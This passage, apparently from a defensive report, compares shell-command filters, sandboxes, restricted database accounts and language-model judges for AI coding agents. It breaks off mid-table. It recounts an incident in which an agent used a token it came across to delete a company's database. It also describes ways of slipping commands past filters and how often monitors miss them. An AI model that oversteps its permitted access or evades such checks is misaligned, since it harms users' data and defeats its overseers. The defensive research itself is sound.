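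For remote services, the remedy depends mostly on the service itself. Railway issues tokens that cover a whole account, one workspace, or one project. The agent's token covered the whole account. If it had covered only a test project, the same request would have failed, however the agent had written it. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make it clear which kind to choose.

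Services can also make deletion reversible. Anyone who deleted storage through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway now applies the delay to both. Railway also recovered the deleted data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

### When the filter and the interpreter disagree

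A filter may parse a line differently from the interpreter that runs it. This command prints a file:

```
cat 'Ana''s notes.txt'
```

Bash reads the argument `'Ana''s notes.txt'` as two adjacent quoted strings and joins them into `Anas notes.txt`. PowerShell reads the doubled single quote as an apostrophe, which gives `Ana's notes.txt`. If a filter parsed a PowerShell command with a Bash grammar, it would check `Anas notes.txt` against its rules while PowerShell opened `Ana's notes.txt`.

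Choosing the right grammar prevents that mistake, but the filter can still differ from the shell in smaller ways. Its parser is usually a separate program from the shell's, and the developers have to reproduce many special cases. After the filter approves a command, the agent software typically passes the original text to the shell, which parses it again. If the two parsers interpret the text differently, the shell runs something other than what the filter approved.

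Li searched for such disagreements in the eight products. A test program gave each command to a product's filter and separately ran it in Bash inside an isolated container. It recorded which programs started and which files changed, then looked for commands that had forbidden effects but that the filter had allowed. The failures had 17 causes, seven of which were parser disagreements. In one case, a fault in a shared parsing library hid part of the input from two products' filters. Li reported the new faults to the developers in November 2026 and withheld the inputs that trigger them.

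One remedy is to accept only a small part of the language. Two parsers are less likely to disagree about plain words joined by `&&` than about rare combinations of quoting and substitution. The short list of forms that Codex splits therefore also reduces the risk of disagreement, but does not eliminate it.

The more thorough remedy is to parse the text once and run the result. ShellPlan does this in five steps:

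1. It parses the text into a plan, and refers the command to a person if the text contains an unsupported form.
2. It checks every command in the plan.
3. It replaces variables and filename patterns itself.
4. It checks the finished arguments again.
5. It passes each argument list directly to the operating system, which starts the program.

The shell never receives the text, so it cannot parse the text differently from the filter. The check in step 4 also catches some values that exist only at run time. If a script contains `$BRANCH`, the filter can check the branch name that the variable holds at that moment against its rules.

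A developer can do the same for simple commands without special software. In Python, `subprocess.run(["git", "status"])` starts Git with one argument and without a shell. The developer loses the shell's command chains, variables and filename patterns.

A filter that keeps those features has to imitate the shell, and errors in the imitation can change the result of a harmless command. Li gives this example:

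```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

Here `cat` should copy the output of the first `echo` into the second. Bash prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan does not connect `cat` to that output, so it prints `test=`. The filter checked the commands it ran, and nothing dangerous happened, but an agent relying on the output would have had the wrong text.

ShellPlan also refers some harmless commands to a person, including 12 of 161 read-only commands in one test. It does not support `cd`, which some agents put at the start of every line.

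Replacing the shell takes a lot of code, which can have security faults of its own. Li's audits of two earlier versions of ShellPlan found 33 faults, 14 of which affected security. An audit of the final version found no way to make it break its stated guarantees, apart from one unusual arrangement of folders. Those guarantees cover only the programs that ShellPlan has descriptions for.

### Operating-system sandboxes

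A sandbox limits what a running program can do, regardless of what the command looked like. A program has to go through the operating system to open a file or a network connection. The sandbox gives the operating system a list of permitted folders and network addresses, and the operating system blocks requests for anything else. The same limits apply to any program the first one starts.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that agent software can check a command before it starts but can't monitor what happens once another program takes over. If `npm test` starts a script that starts a third program, a command filter has checked only `npm test`, whereas a sandbox restricts all three.

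NVIDIA's security team considers three limits essential:

- The agent's programs can connect only to approved network addresses.
- They can't write files outside the project folder.
- They can't change configuration files, even inside the project folder, because other software may later run commands from those files outside the sandbox.

With these limits in place, the team expects command-specific rules to be largely redundant, but says they may still help if someone has misconfigured the sandbox.

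A sandbox would have reduced the damage from the Steam bug, even if no one had predicted that the variable could be empty. If the updater could write only to `/opt/steam`, the shell would still have produced `rm -rf /*`, but the operating system would have blocked deletions outside that folder.

Li built 116 test cases, in three sets, to get past command filters, and ran them in the sandbox that Codex uses on Linux. In read-only mode, the sandbox prevented lasting changes to the monitored files in every case, regardless of wording. The cases included 55 in which ordinary inspection programs write files or start other programs.

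A sandbox can't determine whether the user wants a permitted change. Coding agents need to write in the project folder, and a program that can write there can usually delete files there too, whether they are unwanted drafts or the only copy of a week's work. When Li switched Codex to the mode that permits such writing, the sandbox protected Git's internal files in all 8 cases and allowed all 20 changes to ordinary project files, as its designers intended.

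Network limits have a similar weakness. A rule that permits connections to a server does not normally distinguish requests for information from requests to delete something. If PocketOS had allowed its agent to reach Railway to publish new versions of its software, a rule allowing that connection would also have allowed the deletion. A sandbox that kept the agent from reading the token might have prevented the deletion, if the token was in a folder the agent did not need.

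The sandbox also has to stay on after the filter approves a command. Li found that one version of Codex ran a command without the sandbox if it matched one of the user's allow rules, even when the user had chosen read-only mode. If the filter approved a command by mistake, the sandbox was no longer there to limit the effects. ShellPlan's decisions, by contrast, never change the sandbox settings.

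### Restricted database accounts

A database server enforces permissions of its own, so a file sandbox on the agent's computer is not enough to protect the data. The administrator can give the agent a separate account with only the rights it needs. For the library's database, that could look like this in PostgreSQL:

```
CREATE ROLE library_reader LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON books TO library_reader;
```

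The first line creates an account, and the second lets it read the table `books`. When a query arrives, PostgreSQL works out which tables it uses and how, then checks whether the account has the necessary rights. The `WITH` query that empties the table `drafts` would fail here, even if the filter checked only the main statement and let it through. Spaces, letter case and unusual grammar don't affect this check, because the database applies it to its own interpretation of the query.

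Administrators have to set the account's rights with care. A PostgreSQL view normally reads its tables with the rights of the view's owner, so an account with access to the view can obtain data from a table that it cannot read directly. Administrators use this deliberately, for example to publish average salaries without the individual ones, but a carelessly written view can reveal too much. Some stored functions also run with their owner's rights.

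Permissions can't distinguish a correct change from a mistaken one. An account allowed to update `books` can correct one title or replace every title with the same word. A read-only account avoids that problem but can still copy every row it can read, and the database can't determine whether the copy will go into a report or onto a stranger's server.

A restricted account protects the data only if the agent has no other way to reach it. At PocketOS, the agent used a token it found while doing something else. NVIDIA recommends supplying passwords to the programs that need them without revealing the passwords to the agent.

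### Checks inside the interpreter

An interpreter can also have code checked before running it. Microsoft's Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), part of Windows, connects interpreters such as PowerShell with the computer's security software. According to Microsoft's *How the Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) helps you defend against malware*, when a script is ready to run, the interpreter sends the script's text through AMSI to the security software, which returns a verdict on whether it is malicious.

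The timing helps with code that a program constructs as it runs. A script may contain a second script in encoded form, decode it and pass it to PowerShell to run. A filter that checks the first script sees the second only in encoded form. AMSI receives the decoded text, because PowerShell can't run the second script without it. AMSI still checks code, but it checks the code the interpreter is about to run rather than the code the agent submitted.

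Microsoft Office uses AMSI differently for macros, the small programs inside documents. As a macro runs, Office logs the system functions the macro calls and the values it passes to them. When the macro calls a function that Microsoft considers high-risk, Office pauses it and sends the log to the security software. If the software flags the macro as malicious, Office closes the session. Because the check happens while the macro is running, it can use actual values, such as the name of a file, but some of the macro's earlier actions may already have taken effect.

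AMSI covers only interpreters that use it. Microsoft lists PowerShell, VBScript and several others, but says AMSI does not currently support Python or Perl. AMSI is also a Windows feature, so it can't check the Bash an agent writes on Linux.

On Windows, an administrator can also restrict PowerShell's language by locking it into Constrained Language Mode, which removes features that give scripts direct access to the operating system's functions. This is the same idea as accepting only a small part of the shell's grammar, but the interpreter enforces the limit, so it doesn't depend on a separate parser reading the command correctly.

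text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2024) explains that the security software, not AMSI itself, decides whether code is malicious, based on its information about threats. The software can recognise code that resembles known attacks, but it has no information about what the user asked the agent to do. A PowerShell script that deletes a folder of old photographs is ordinary code, so the scan is unlikely to stop it even if the agent has chosen the wrong folder.

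## How do the two methods compare in tests?

In the most detailed test so far, CARE, a parse-based filter built by Liu and colleagues, caught more than four times as many dangerous commands as a keyword filter. Most of its advantage came from its information about what commands do, and parsing alone added little. Li's later test of eight coding agents supports parsing more strongly, because many of the commands combined features of the shell's grammar that a simple search handles badly.

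### How CARE scores a command

CARE checks a command in five steps:

1. It normalises the text, for example by decoding encoded text and removing commands that only launch another command.
2. It parses the result into a tree with bashlex, an open-source parser for Bash.
3. It gives the command four scores from 0 to 1, for its meaning, the paths it touches, known dangerous patterns and its structure.
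4. It combines the scores and compares the total with two cut-offs.
5. It sends some of the commands between the cut-offs to a language model, the judge, which answers "safe" or "dangerous".

If the text does not parse and also contains a high-risk word, CARE blocks it without calculating a total. Otherwise the total is a weighted sum:

```
total = 0.3 × meaning + 0.3 × path + 0.3 × pattern + 0.1 × structure
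```

CARE allows a command with a total below 0.15, blocks one with a total of 0.35 or more, and treats anything in between as a warning. Liu and colleagues chose the weights and cut-offs using 1,313 commands that they kept out of the test. The total is not the probability that a command is dangerous.

The meaning score depends mainly on the command's name. CARE has a list of about 250 names in nine classes. Commands that only read, such as `ls`, score 0. Commands that write local files, such as `cp`, score 0.15, those that use the network score 0.40, and the most destructive score 1. Unlisted commands score 0.35. Risky options or targets can raise the score.

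The path score depends on which files the command reads or writes. Reading an ordinary system settings file scores 0.10, and writing to one scores 0.70. Files in the project folder score 0, and files that hold secrets score at least 0.85 whether the command reads or writes them. If a command involves several files, its path score is the highest of their scores.

To calculate the pattern score, CARE compares the command with 139 known dangerous patterns. The score for a match is the confidence Liu and colleagues assigned to the pattern, multiplied by a weight for the pattern's source. The weight is 1 for patterns from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and 0.85 for those from GTFOBins, a public list of Unix programs that people can misuse. Patterns without a public source have a weight of 0.60.

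The structure score comes from the most suspicious construction in the parse tree. An ordinary pipe (`|`) scores 0.05, and a substitution such as `$(date)` scores 0.30. Passing output to an interpreter that will run it as code scores 1.

One of the study's examples is a harmless command that copies a folder of finished software to another computer:

```
rsync -avz ./build/ admin@gpu01:/data/
```

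It scores 0.40 for meaning because it uses the network, and 0.75 for pattern because it matches a rule about transfers between computers. The other two scores are 0:

```
total = 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.345
```

This falls just short of a block, so the command went to the judge, which allowed it. Without the judge, CARE blocks every command that gets a warning, so it would have stopped the copy.

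In CARE, a perfect score for meaning, path or pattern adds only 0.3 to the total, so none of them can reach 0.35 alone. CARE therefore has extra rules that turn a warning into a block when one piece of evidence is very strong, such as access to a file of secrets. Structure adds at most 0.1, which is too little even for a warning. An unlisted command with nothing else suspicious about it totals 0.105, so CARE allows it, as a denylist would, even though CARE parses commands.

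### The main test

Of the 220 dangerous commands in the main test, 137 came from Atomic Red Team, a public collection of security tests, and 71 from RedCode-Exec, a set of attack tasks for coding agents. Liu and colleagues added 12 well-known attacks. Most of the 329 harmless commands came from NL2Bash, a collection of shell commands with English descriptions, and the other 30 were everyday developer commands.

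| Filter | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter (22 regular expressions) | 17.27% | 0.00% | 0.01 ms |
| OpenClaw4Layer | 57.27% | 0.30% | 0.02 ms |
| CARE without the judge | 75.91% | 1.82% | 0.34 ms |
| CARE with the judge | 75.91% | 0.91% | 2.32 ms |

CARE marked 117 commands as warnings. Its extra rules decided 94 of them, and the judge decided the other 23. The judge allowed three, all harmless copies between computers, and blocked the other 20. The improvement from allowing those three is small enough to be due to chance.

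OpenClaw4Layer, which Liu and colleagues rebuilt from a published design, also uses fixed rules and no language model. It caught 126 dangerous commands at almost the same speed as the keyword filter and blocked only one harmless command. A fast filter with fixed rules can therefore do much better than the keyword filter's 17.27%.

The keyword filter did badly partly because its 22 expressions covered few kinds of danger, mainly destructive commands and data theft. The largest group in the test, by the study's rough labels, was 80 commands that reach outside the agent's working folder. The keyword filter caught one of them, and CARE caught 50. The gap was smaller for the 26 destructive commands, where the keyword filter had suitable rules. The keyword filter caught 13 of those, and CARE caught 23.

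### Commands with altered spelling

For another test, Liu and colleagues rewrote 50 dangerous commands in five ways each and mixed the resulting 250 commands with 250 harmless ones. They report the results as F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, the share of blocks that are correct, and it is low if either of these is low. In counts:

```
                       2 × dangerous blocked
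F1 = ─────────────────────────────────────────────────────────────
     2 × dangerous blocked + harmless blocked + dangerous allowed
```

The keyword filter blocked 98 of the altered commands, allowed 152 and blocked one harmless command, which gives it an F1 of 56.16%. CARE without the judge had an F1 of 87.92%.

A useless filter can still get a fairly high F1 score. When half the commands are dangerous, a filter that blocks everything has a detection rate of 100% and a precision of 50%, which gives an F1 of 66.7%, higher than the keyword filter's. CARE's F1 is well above 66.7%, but CARE also blocked 33 of the 250 harmless commands.

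The study's appendix gives detection rates for each kind of change:

| What changed | Keyword filter | CARE without the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Whitespace and word separators | 54% | 94% |
| Text split across variables | 48% | 90% |
| Commands nested inside others | 46% | 92% |
| Escapes and encoding | 24% | 84% |
| Wrappers around the command | 24% | 98% |
| All 250 commands | 39.2% | 91.6% |

The first row comes closest to testing the problem of extra spaces, though it also includes commands that change which characters the shell treats as separators. The keyword filter missed 23 of the 50 commands in this row, and CARE missed three.

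The appendix's 91.6% corresponds to 229 commands, while CARE's F1 score implies 222. The difference is too small to affect the comparison.

The keyword filter caught a larger share of these altered commands than of the unaltered ones in the main test, presumably because the 50 original commands suited its rules better. Without its score on those originals, nobody can tell how many of its misses the alterations caused. The test also doesn't separate the effect of normalisation from that of parsing. CARE removes many wrappers and encodings before parsing, so a keyword filter with the same normaliser might have closed part of the gap.

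### What parsing contributed

Liu and colleagues removed one layer of CARE at a time and repeated the main test without the judge:

| Layer removed | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Dangerous commands lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.91% | 1.82% | – |
| Parsing and structure | 73.18% | 1.82% | 6 |
| Patterns | 60.91% | 0.30% | 33 |
| Paths | 52.73% | 1.52% | 51 |
| Meaning | 42.27% | 1.82% | 74 |

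Removing the parser cost six detections and saved no harmless commands. Removing the information about what commands mean cost 74.

The structure score's low weight in the formula explains little of this. When Liu and colleagues weighted all four scores equally, which raised the structure score's weight from 0.1 to 0.25, CARE caught two more dangerous commands and blocked three more harmless ones.

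A better explanation is that most commands in the main test have a simple form. CARE has to find a command's name to score its meaning, and in a plain command the name is the first word. The other layers still produced scores without the parser, so a simpler way of dividing the text must have been enough for most commands. Parsing should matter more for nested or disguised commands, but the study does not repeat the experiment on the altered commands.

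The gap between 17.27% and 75.91% therefore does not isolate the effect of parsing. CARE also had a normaliser, over six times as many patterns, a list of command names and a table of sensitive paths. Its developers had tuned it on commands from the same collections as the test, although they did not split variants of one template between the tuning and test sets. A keyword filter could also use much of this material. For example, a list of dangerous command names works on raw text, though less reliably.

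A fair test would apply the same rules to the raw text and then to the parsed arguments. CARE without its parser comes closest to this test, and detected 73.18% of the dangerous commands.

### Where the keyword filter won

On the attack code from Exploit-DB, where the keyword filter beat the full version of CARE, it also beat CARE without the judge, with an F1 of 81.52% against 67.98%. These scores and the reported false-positive rates imply the following counts, out of 123 dangerous and 123 harmless commands:

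| Filter | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 86 | 2 |
| CARE without the judge | 69 | 11 |
| Language model as the only filter | 88 | 27 |

The keyword filter did better than CARE on both measures. CARE's F1 score was barely above the 66.7% that a filter would get by blocking every command. The language model caught only two more attacks than the keyword filter and blocked 25 more harmless commands.

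CARE's patterns came from MITRE ATT&CK, GTFOBins and CARE's own developers, not from Exploit-DB. The 22 regular expressions happened to include stock phrases from Exploit-DB. In both this test and the main one, the filter whose rules better matched the commands did better, whether or not it had a parser.

### Eight products under the same policy

Li's test of eight coding agents is better evidence about parsing. All eight ran under the same read-only policy, as far as their settings allowed. The test used 405 attacks that combined different features of the shell's grammar, the 55 commands that misuse ordinary inspection programs, and 161 harmless commands that only read.

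| Product | How it divides the command | Grammar attacks allowed | Inspection-program attacks allowed | Harmless commands not approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | tokens | 55.8% | 74.5% | 2.5% |
| Cline | regular expressions and tokens | 44.0% | 80.0% | not comparable |
| Qwen Code | parse tree | 54.6% | 85.5% | 1.9% |
| Gemini CLI | parse tree | 4.0% | 74.5% | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | parse tree | 3.7% | 74.5% | 2.5% |
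| Continue | parse tree | 3.7% | 16.4% | 11.2% |
| Codex | parse tree | 3.0% | 70.9% | 23.0% |
| Mistral Vibe | parse tree | 1.5% | 36.4% | 17.4% |

Five of the six products that build a parse tree allowed 4.0% or less of the grammar attacks, while the two products that don't build one allowed about half. Parsing did not always lead to more interruptions. OpenCode, which builds a parse tree, held up the same share of harmless commands as Roo Code, which does not, but Roo Code allowed 15 times as many grammar attacks.

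Qwen Code is the exception. Its parser correctly recognises nested commands and it asks about them by default, but a fault in how it ranks its rules lets an allow rule for the outer command override the decision to ask.

Parse trees made little difference against the inspection-program attacks because these commands have a simple structure. Four of the six products that use a parse tree allowed more than 70% of the attacks, much like the two products that don't. CARE's results fit this pattern, since the main test consisted largely of plainly written commands and information about their meaning mattered most.

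The policy also affected the results. In Li's test on a further set of 968 attacks, Gemini CLI allowed 4.2% under the read-only policy and 22.3% under a broader policy built around a denylist, with the same parser.

According to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026), ten of eleven open-source agents failed to stop harmful shell commands in an earlier survey, Adversa AI's *GuardFall*. The other agent, Continue, analyses command structure and blocked every attack tried.

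### Language models as judges

A language model can also check every command by itself. Liu and colleagues tried six such judges on the main test. Three used Qwen3-Coder, a programming model with 30 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers). The other three were smaller models from IBM, Meta and OpenAI, made to detect harmful text in general rather than for shell commands.

| Judge | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Average time |
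|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder with a list of dangers | 67.27% | 11.25% | 46 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder with a general safety instruction | 63.18% | 17.02% | 48 ms |
| Qwen3-Coder inside NeMo Guardrails | 58.18% | 7.60% | 95 ms |
| Granite Guardian (IBM) | 82.27% | 45.90% | 17 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 39.55% | 1.22% | 50 ms |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard (OpenAI) | 30.00% | 1.82% | 460 ms |

Only Granite Guardian caught more dangerous commands than CARE, but it also blocked nearly half the harmless ones. When CARE calls its judge, the delay is similar to the other judges' delays, and the slowest 1% of CARE's checks took at least about 50 milliseconds.

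The judges were better at catching disguised commands. Qwen3-Coder with the list of dangers caught 98.4% of the 250 altered commands, more than CARE did, but it also blocked a quarter of the harmless commands in that test. It may have caught so many because it treated the altered spelling itself as a sign of danger, or because the 50 original commands were unusually blatant.

These models are much weaker than the best ones available now, so the table is a poor guide to what a judge can achieve. Li compared a newer model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with other filters while ten different models worked as agents. Each agent attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless tasks under each defence, with nobody available to approve commands:

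| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, of 90 | Harmless tasks completed, of 100 | Median checking time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 93 | 0 |
| Roo Code's token-based filter | 56 | 84 | 2.1 ms |
| Language model judge | 6 | 87 | 6.1 s |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 74 | 1.3 ms |

The token-based filter prevented few attacks. The judge prevented most attacks but took thousands of times longer than ShellPlan, Li's parse-based filter. Contacting a remote server took up part of that time.

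ShellPlan prevented the most harmless work, largely because four of the ten harmless tasks were designed to require shell features that it does not support. On the other six, agents completed 49 of 60 attempts with ShellPlan and 50 with the judge. Li designed both ShellPlan and the tasks, so a test by someone else might be less favourable to it.

A judge can also use information that no grammar provides. In Claude Code, Anthropic gives the reviewing model the user's messages along with the agent's commands, so it can consider whether the user asked for a push. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to persuade the reviewer to approve something. When Anthropic's engineers added those explanations and the output of earlier commands, the reviewer did worse at recognising overeager actions.

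### Why adding a judge let more harm through

CARE's judge was a drawback in a test on model-written attacks. Liu and colleagues gave Qwen3-Coder requests for harmful actions, collected 600 commands it wrote, and ran each one in an isolated container. They measured realised harm, the share of the 600 commands that a filter allowed and that then ran successfully. This measure does not account for how much damage a command did.

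| Filter | Commands blocked | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 74.83% |
| Keyword filter | 8.17% | 72.67% |
| CARE without the judge | 54.00% | 37.33% |
| CARE with the judge | 38.67% | 52.50% |

In counts, the judge released 92 commands that CARE would otherwise have blocked, and 91 of them ran successfully.

The judge could not have reduced the harm, because it reviews only commands that CARE would otherwise block. The judge was useful on the main test because the three commands it released were harmless, but in this test every command came from a request for something harmful.

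The test doesn't show why the judge released so many, even though it was told to answer "dangerous" when in doubt. Liu and colleagues suspect it was too lenient because the same model, Qwen3-Coder, wrote the commands. Judges from other companies don't settle the question because their results varied. Llama Guard 3 and GPT-OSS-Safeguard allowed even more harm, about 70% each, while Granite Guardian held it to 26.33% by blocking 72% of the commands. A test with different models writing and judging the commands would be more informative.

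Another possibility is that commands written from a plain request look like ordinary work. The altered commands look strange, and adding the judge lowered CARE's detection rate on them by less than one percentage point.

Anthropic found a similar trade-off in its own reviewing model, which works in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons for longer, but only about actions the first flagged, so it too can release actions but cannot block any that the first let through.

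| Anthropic's reviewing model | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data theft missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion, but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. CARE's judge could not have made this mistake, because it is not given the user's request.

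To catch more attacks with a judge, a developer has to send it commands that the first check allowed. In CARE's main test, this would have added up to 376 commands to the 23 unclear ones the judge reviewed, losing most of the speed that CARE gains from its fixed rules.

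## How many harmless commands are blocked, and what does that cost?

Keyword filters tend to block harmless text that mentions a dangerous command. Parsing fixes this, but parse-based filters tend to block harmless code that they can't analyse, so parsing doesn't guarantee fewer false positives overall. In several tests, a simple keyword filter blocked far fewer harmless commands than CARE, the parse-based filter built by Liu and colleagues.

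### Mentioning a command and using it

Suppose a keyword filter blocks any text that contains `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. It will block all four of these lines:

```
git commit -m "Warn readers about rm -rf"
grep -rn "rm -rf" scripts/
ls scripts    # look for rm -rf before running these
rm -rf drafts
```

The first line saves changes with a message, the second searches some scripts for the phrase, and the third lists a folder's contents and ends with a comment. All three contain `rm -rf`, but only the fourth line runs it.

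Coding agents often legitimately mention dangerous commands when they write documentation, bug reports and tests. In April 2026, one developer's keyword filter blocked such text twice in two days. The first time, the agent was writing a journal entry about a command the filter had blocked earlier. The second time, the developer was preparing a script that contained the forbidden phrases to demonstrate the fault.

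A parse-based filter can tell these lines apart. The search produces the argument list `["grep", "-rn", "rm -rf", "scripts/"]`, where the phrase is one argument of `grep`, so a rule for the command `rm` does not match. The comment does not appear in any argument list.

A keyword filter can avoid some of these errors by matching `rm -rf` only at the start of the text or just after an operator such as `&&`. That would allow the first three lines. It would still block a multi-line note if one line began with `rm -rf`, and it would miss a real `rm -rf` command that follows a launcher such as `sudo`.

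Notes of several lines can trouble parse-based filters too. Agents often write them with a heredoc, a block of text that the shell passes to a command:

```
cat > notes.md <<EOF
Never run rm -rf on the shared folder.
EOF
```

The shell carries out any substitutions in this block, so the text can contain commands as well as data. cc-safety-net, a filter for coding agents, searched the raw text of such blocks and stopped some harmless ones. Since version 2.0.11, it has treated a block as plain data if it contains no dollar sign, backtick or backslash. It still searches the raw text of other blocks, such as a note that includes a price with a dollar sign.

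### Harmless code that the filter can't analyse

A filter that fails closed will stop some harmless commands by design. In Claude Code's manual mode, `wc -l src/*.py`, which counts lines of code, runs without a prompt, but `sort *.txt` needs approval because the pattern could expand into an option that writes a file. According to Anthropic's documentation, no saved rule can prevent the prompt for `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, because Claude Code would interpret the `*` in the rule as a wildcard. The user has to approve the command each time or write a separate program to approve it.

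AndersHeie (2026) reported in *Add option to disable 'Command contains quoted characters in flag names' warning* that after an update, Claude Code prompted the user about ordinary commands such as `git commit -m "message"`, even though an allow rule covered them. The only workaround the user found was a rule that allowed every shell command.

The documentation of runok, the open-source filter, shows the same warning for two chained Git commands that only display information, with an `echo` between them. Another warning appeared when the agent put a comment on the line above `git log`. The developer attributes the warning about quotation marks to text-based parsing. If that is right, a better parser would have prevented it.

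A post on Google's developer forum, *Allow List fails to auto-approve commands with complex quoted arguments (PowerShell)*, describes a similar problem on Windows. Commands on the user's allowlist ran automatically with simple arguments but needed approval when a quoted argument contained backslashes, brackets, commas or percent signs. The user suspected the software was splitting the arguments incorrectly.

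Harmless commands are also blocked for reasons other than grammar. cc-safety-net used to block commands from Amp, another coding agent, whenever they ran in a folder outside the project. It now finds the folder's real location and checks the command there. If it can't find that location, it blocks the command.

### Why CARE blocked more than the keyword filter

In CARE's main test, the keyword filter blocked none of the 329 harmless commands and CARE blocked three, or six without its judge, the language model that reviews unclear cases. The gap was much wider in three other tests, where Liu and colleagues paired each set of attacks with an equal number of harmless commands:

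| Attacks in the test | Harmless commands | Keyword filter | CARE without the judge | CARE with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of ordinary programs (GTFOBins) | 69 | 0.00% | 15.94% | 13.04% |
| Altered spelling | 250 | 0.40% | 13.20% | 11.60% |
| Published attack code (Exploit-DB) | 123 | 1.63% | 8.94% | 8.13% |

The percentages are false-positive rates.

The harmless commands came from a pool of 547. Liu and colleagues chose 170 of them, such as a command that deletes temporary files, because they look dangerous. These partly explain why CARE did worse here than in the main test. Liu and colleagues excluded commands from the other 377 if they contained words that a simple regular expression would flag, which favours the keyword filter. A collection of example commands probably also contains few commit messages or bug reports that quote `rm -rf`, so the tests may understate how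 often a keyword filter would interrupt a working agent.

The keyword filter had low false-positive rates mainly because it blocked few commands of any kind, and a filter with no rules would have a rate of zero. In the main test, it stopped 38 of the 549 commands, and all 38 were dangerous. CARE without the judge stopped 173. In the GTFOBins test, the reported scores imply that the keyword filter blocked 24 of the 69 attacks and CARE blocked 41.

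Exploit-DB is the exception, because the keyword filter's phrases happened to suit that collection.

Parsing does not seem to have caused CARE's false positives, since removing the parser in the main test let no more harmless commands through. Removing the list of dangerous patterns let five more harmless commands through, but it also reduced detections by 33.

### Moving the cut-off

A developer can trade detection for fewer false positives by changing how much evidence the filter needs before it blocks. Without the judge, CARE blocks every command whose total score reaches the lower of its two cut-offs. Liu and colleagues repeated the main test with six values:

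| Lower cut-off | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Dangerous commands blocked, of 220 | Harmless commands blocked, of 329 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 96.82% | 26.14% | 213 | 86 |
| 0.10 | 96.82% | 23.10% | 213 | 76 |
| 0.15 (default) | 75.91% | 1.82% | 167 | 6 |
| 0.20 | 65.00% | 1.82% | 143 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 48.18% | 1.82% | 106 | 6 |
| 0.30 | 35.91% | 1.52% | 79 | 5 |

There is little reason to raise the cut-off from the default to 0.30, because that unblocks only one harmless command and lets 88 more dangerous ones through. Lowering it to 0.10 catches 46 more dangerous commands but blocks 70 more harmless ones, and going down to 0.05 blocks still more harmless commands without catching any more dangerous ones.

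CARE's scoring formula explains at least part of the jump between the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.10. A command whose name is not on CARE's list scores 0.105 if nothing else about it is suspicious, and an ordinary download scores 0.12. CARE allows both at 0.15 but blocks both at 0.10. At the lower threshold, it therefore treats unlisted commands as an allowlist would, blocking all of them, both dangerous and harmless.

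### What happens when danger is rare

Dangerous commands are much rarer in ordinary use than in the main test, but nobody can calculate their true share from public collections of commands. Liu and colleagues use 1% as an illustration.

At full CARE's detection rate of 75.91%, the filter catches about 76 of the 100 and misses 24. At its false-positive rate of 0.91%, it also blocks about 90 of the 9,900 harmless commands. It therefore blocks 166 commands in all, and only 76 of those blocks, or 46%, are correct. In general:

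```
                                  p × d
share of blocks correct = ─────────────────────
                           p × d + (1 − p) × f
```

Here `p` is the share of commands that are dangerous, `d` is the detection rate and `f` is the false-positive rate. The same calculation gives very different results for other filters and other false-positive rates:

| Filter and false-positive rate | Dangerous caught | Dangerous missed | Harmless blocked | Share of blocks correct |
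|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter, 0.00% (main test) | 17 | 83 | 0 | 100% |
| Keyword filter, 1.63% (Exploit-DB test) | 17 | 83 | 161 | 10% |
| CARE with the judge, 0.91% (main test) | 76 | 24 | 90 | 46% |
| CARE without the judge, 1.82% (main test) | 76 | 24 | 180 | 30% |
| CARE with the judge, 13.04% (GTFOBins test) | 76 | 24 | 1,291 | 6% |

All five rows use the detection rates from the main test, so the second and fifth combine results from different tests. The outcome depends strongly on which harmless commands the filter checks. At 13.04%, CARE blocks about 17 harmless commands for each dangerous one it catches.

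The keyword filter's perfect score in the first row is also uncertain. It blocked none of 329 harmless commands, but its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would block about 90 harmless commands in 10,000, as many as CARE, while catching 17 dangerous ones.

The choice of cut-off also depends on how common dangerous commands are. If 100 of 10,000 commands are dangerous, lowering CARE's cut-off from 0.15 to 0.10 would catch about 21 more of them and block about 2,100 more harmless commands, or about 100 false alarms for each extra dangerous command caught. That could be worthwhile if the command might destroy a company's only database, but not if it might delete a file that Git can restore.

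### The cost to an agent's work

A low rate per command adds up over a session. If each command has the same independent chance of a false block, the chance of at least one in `n` harmless commands is:

```
1 − (1 − f)ⁿ
```

If blocks are independent, a false-block rate of 0.91% gives a session of 100 harmless commands a 60% chance of at least one false block. At a rate of 13.04%, a session of ten harmless commands has a 75% chance. Real blocks cluster because an agent working on one task tends to repeat the same kind of command, so some sessions would have many false blocks and others none.

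Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 300 harmless tasks, such as counting the different browsers that visited a website in the past hour. In one version the agent had a single attempt, and in the other it had up to five turns, so it could try again after a block or an error:

| Filter | Tasks completed, one attempt | Commands blocked, one attempt | Tasks completed, up to five turns | Commands blocked, up to five turns | Average turns |
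|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 172 | 0 | 196 | 0 | 1.69 |
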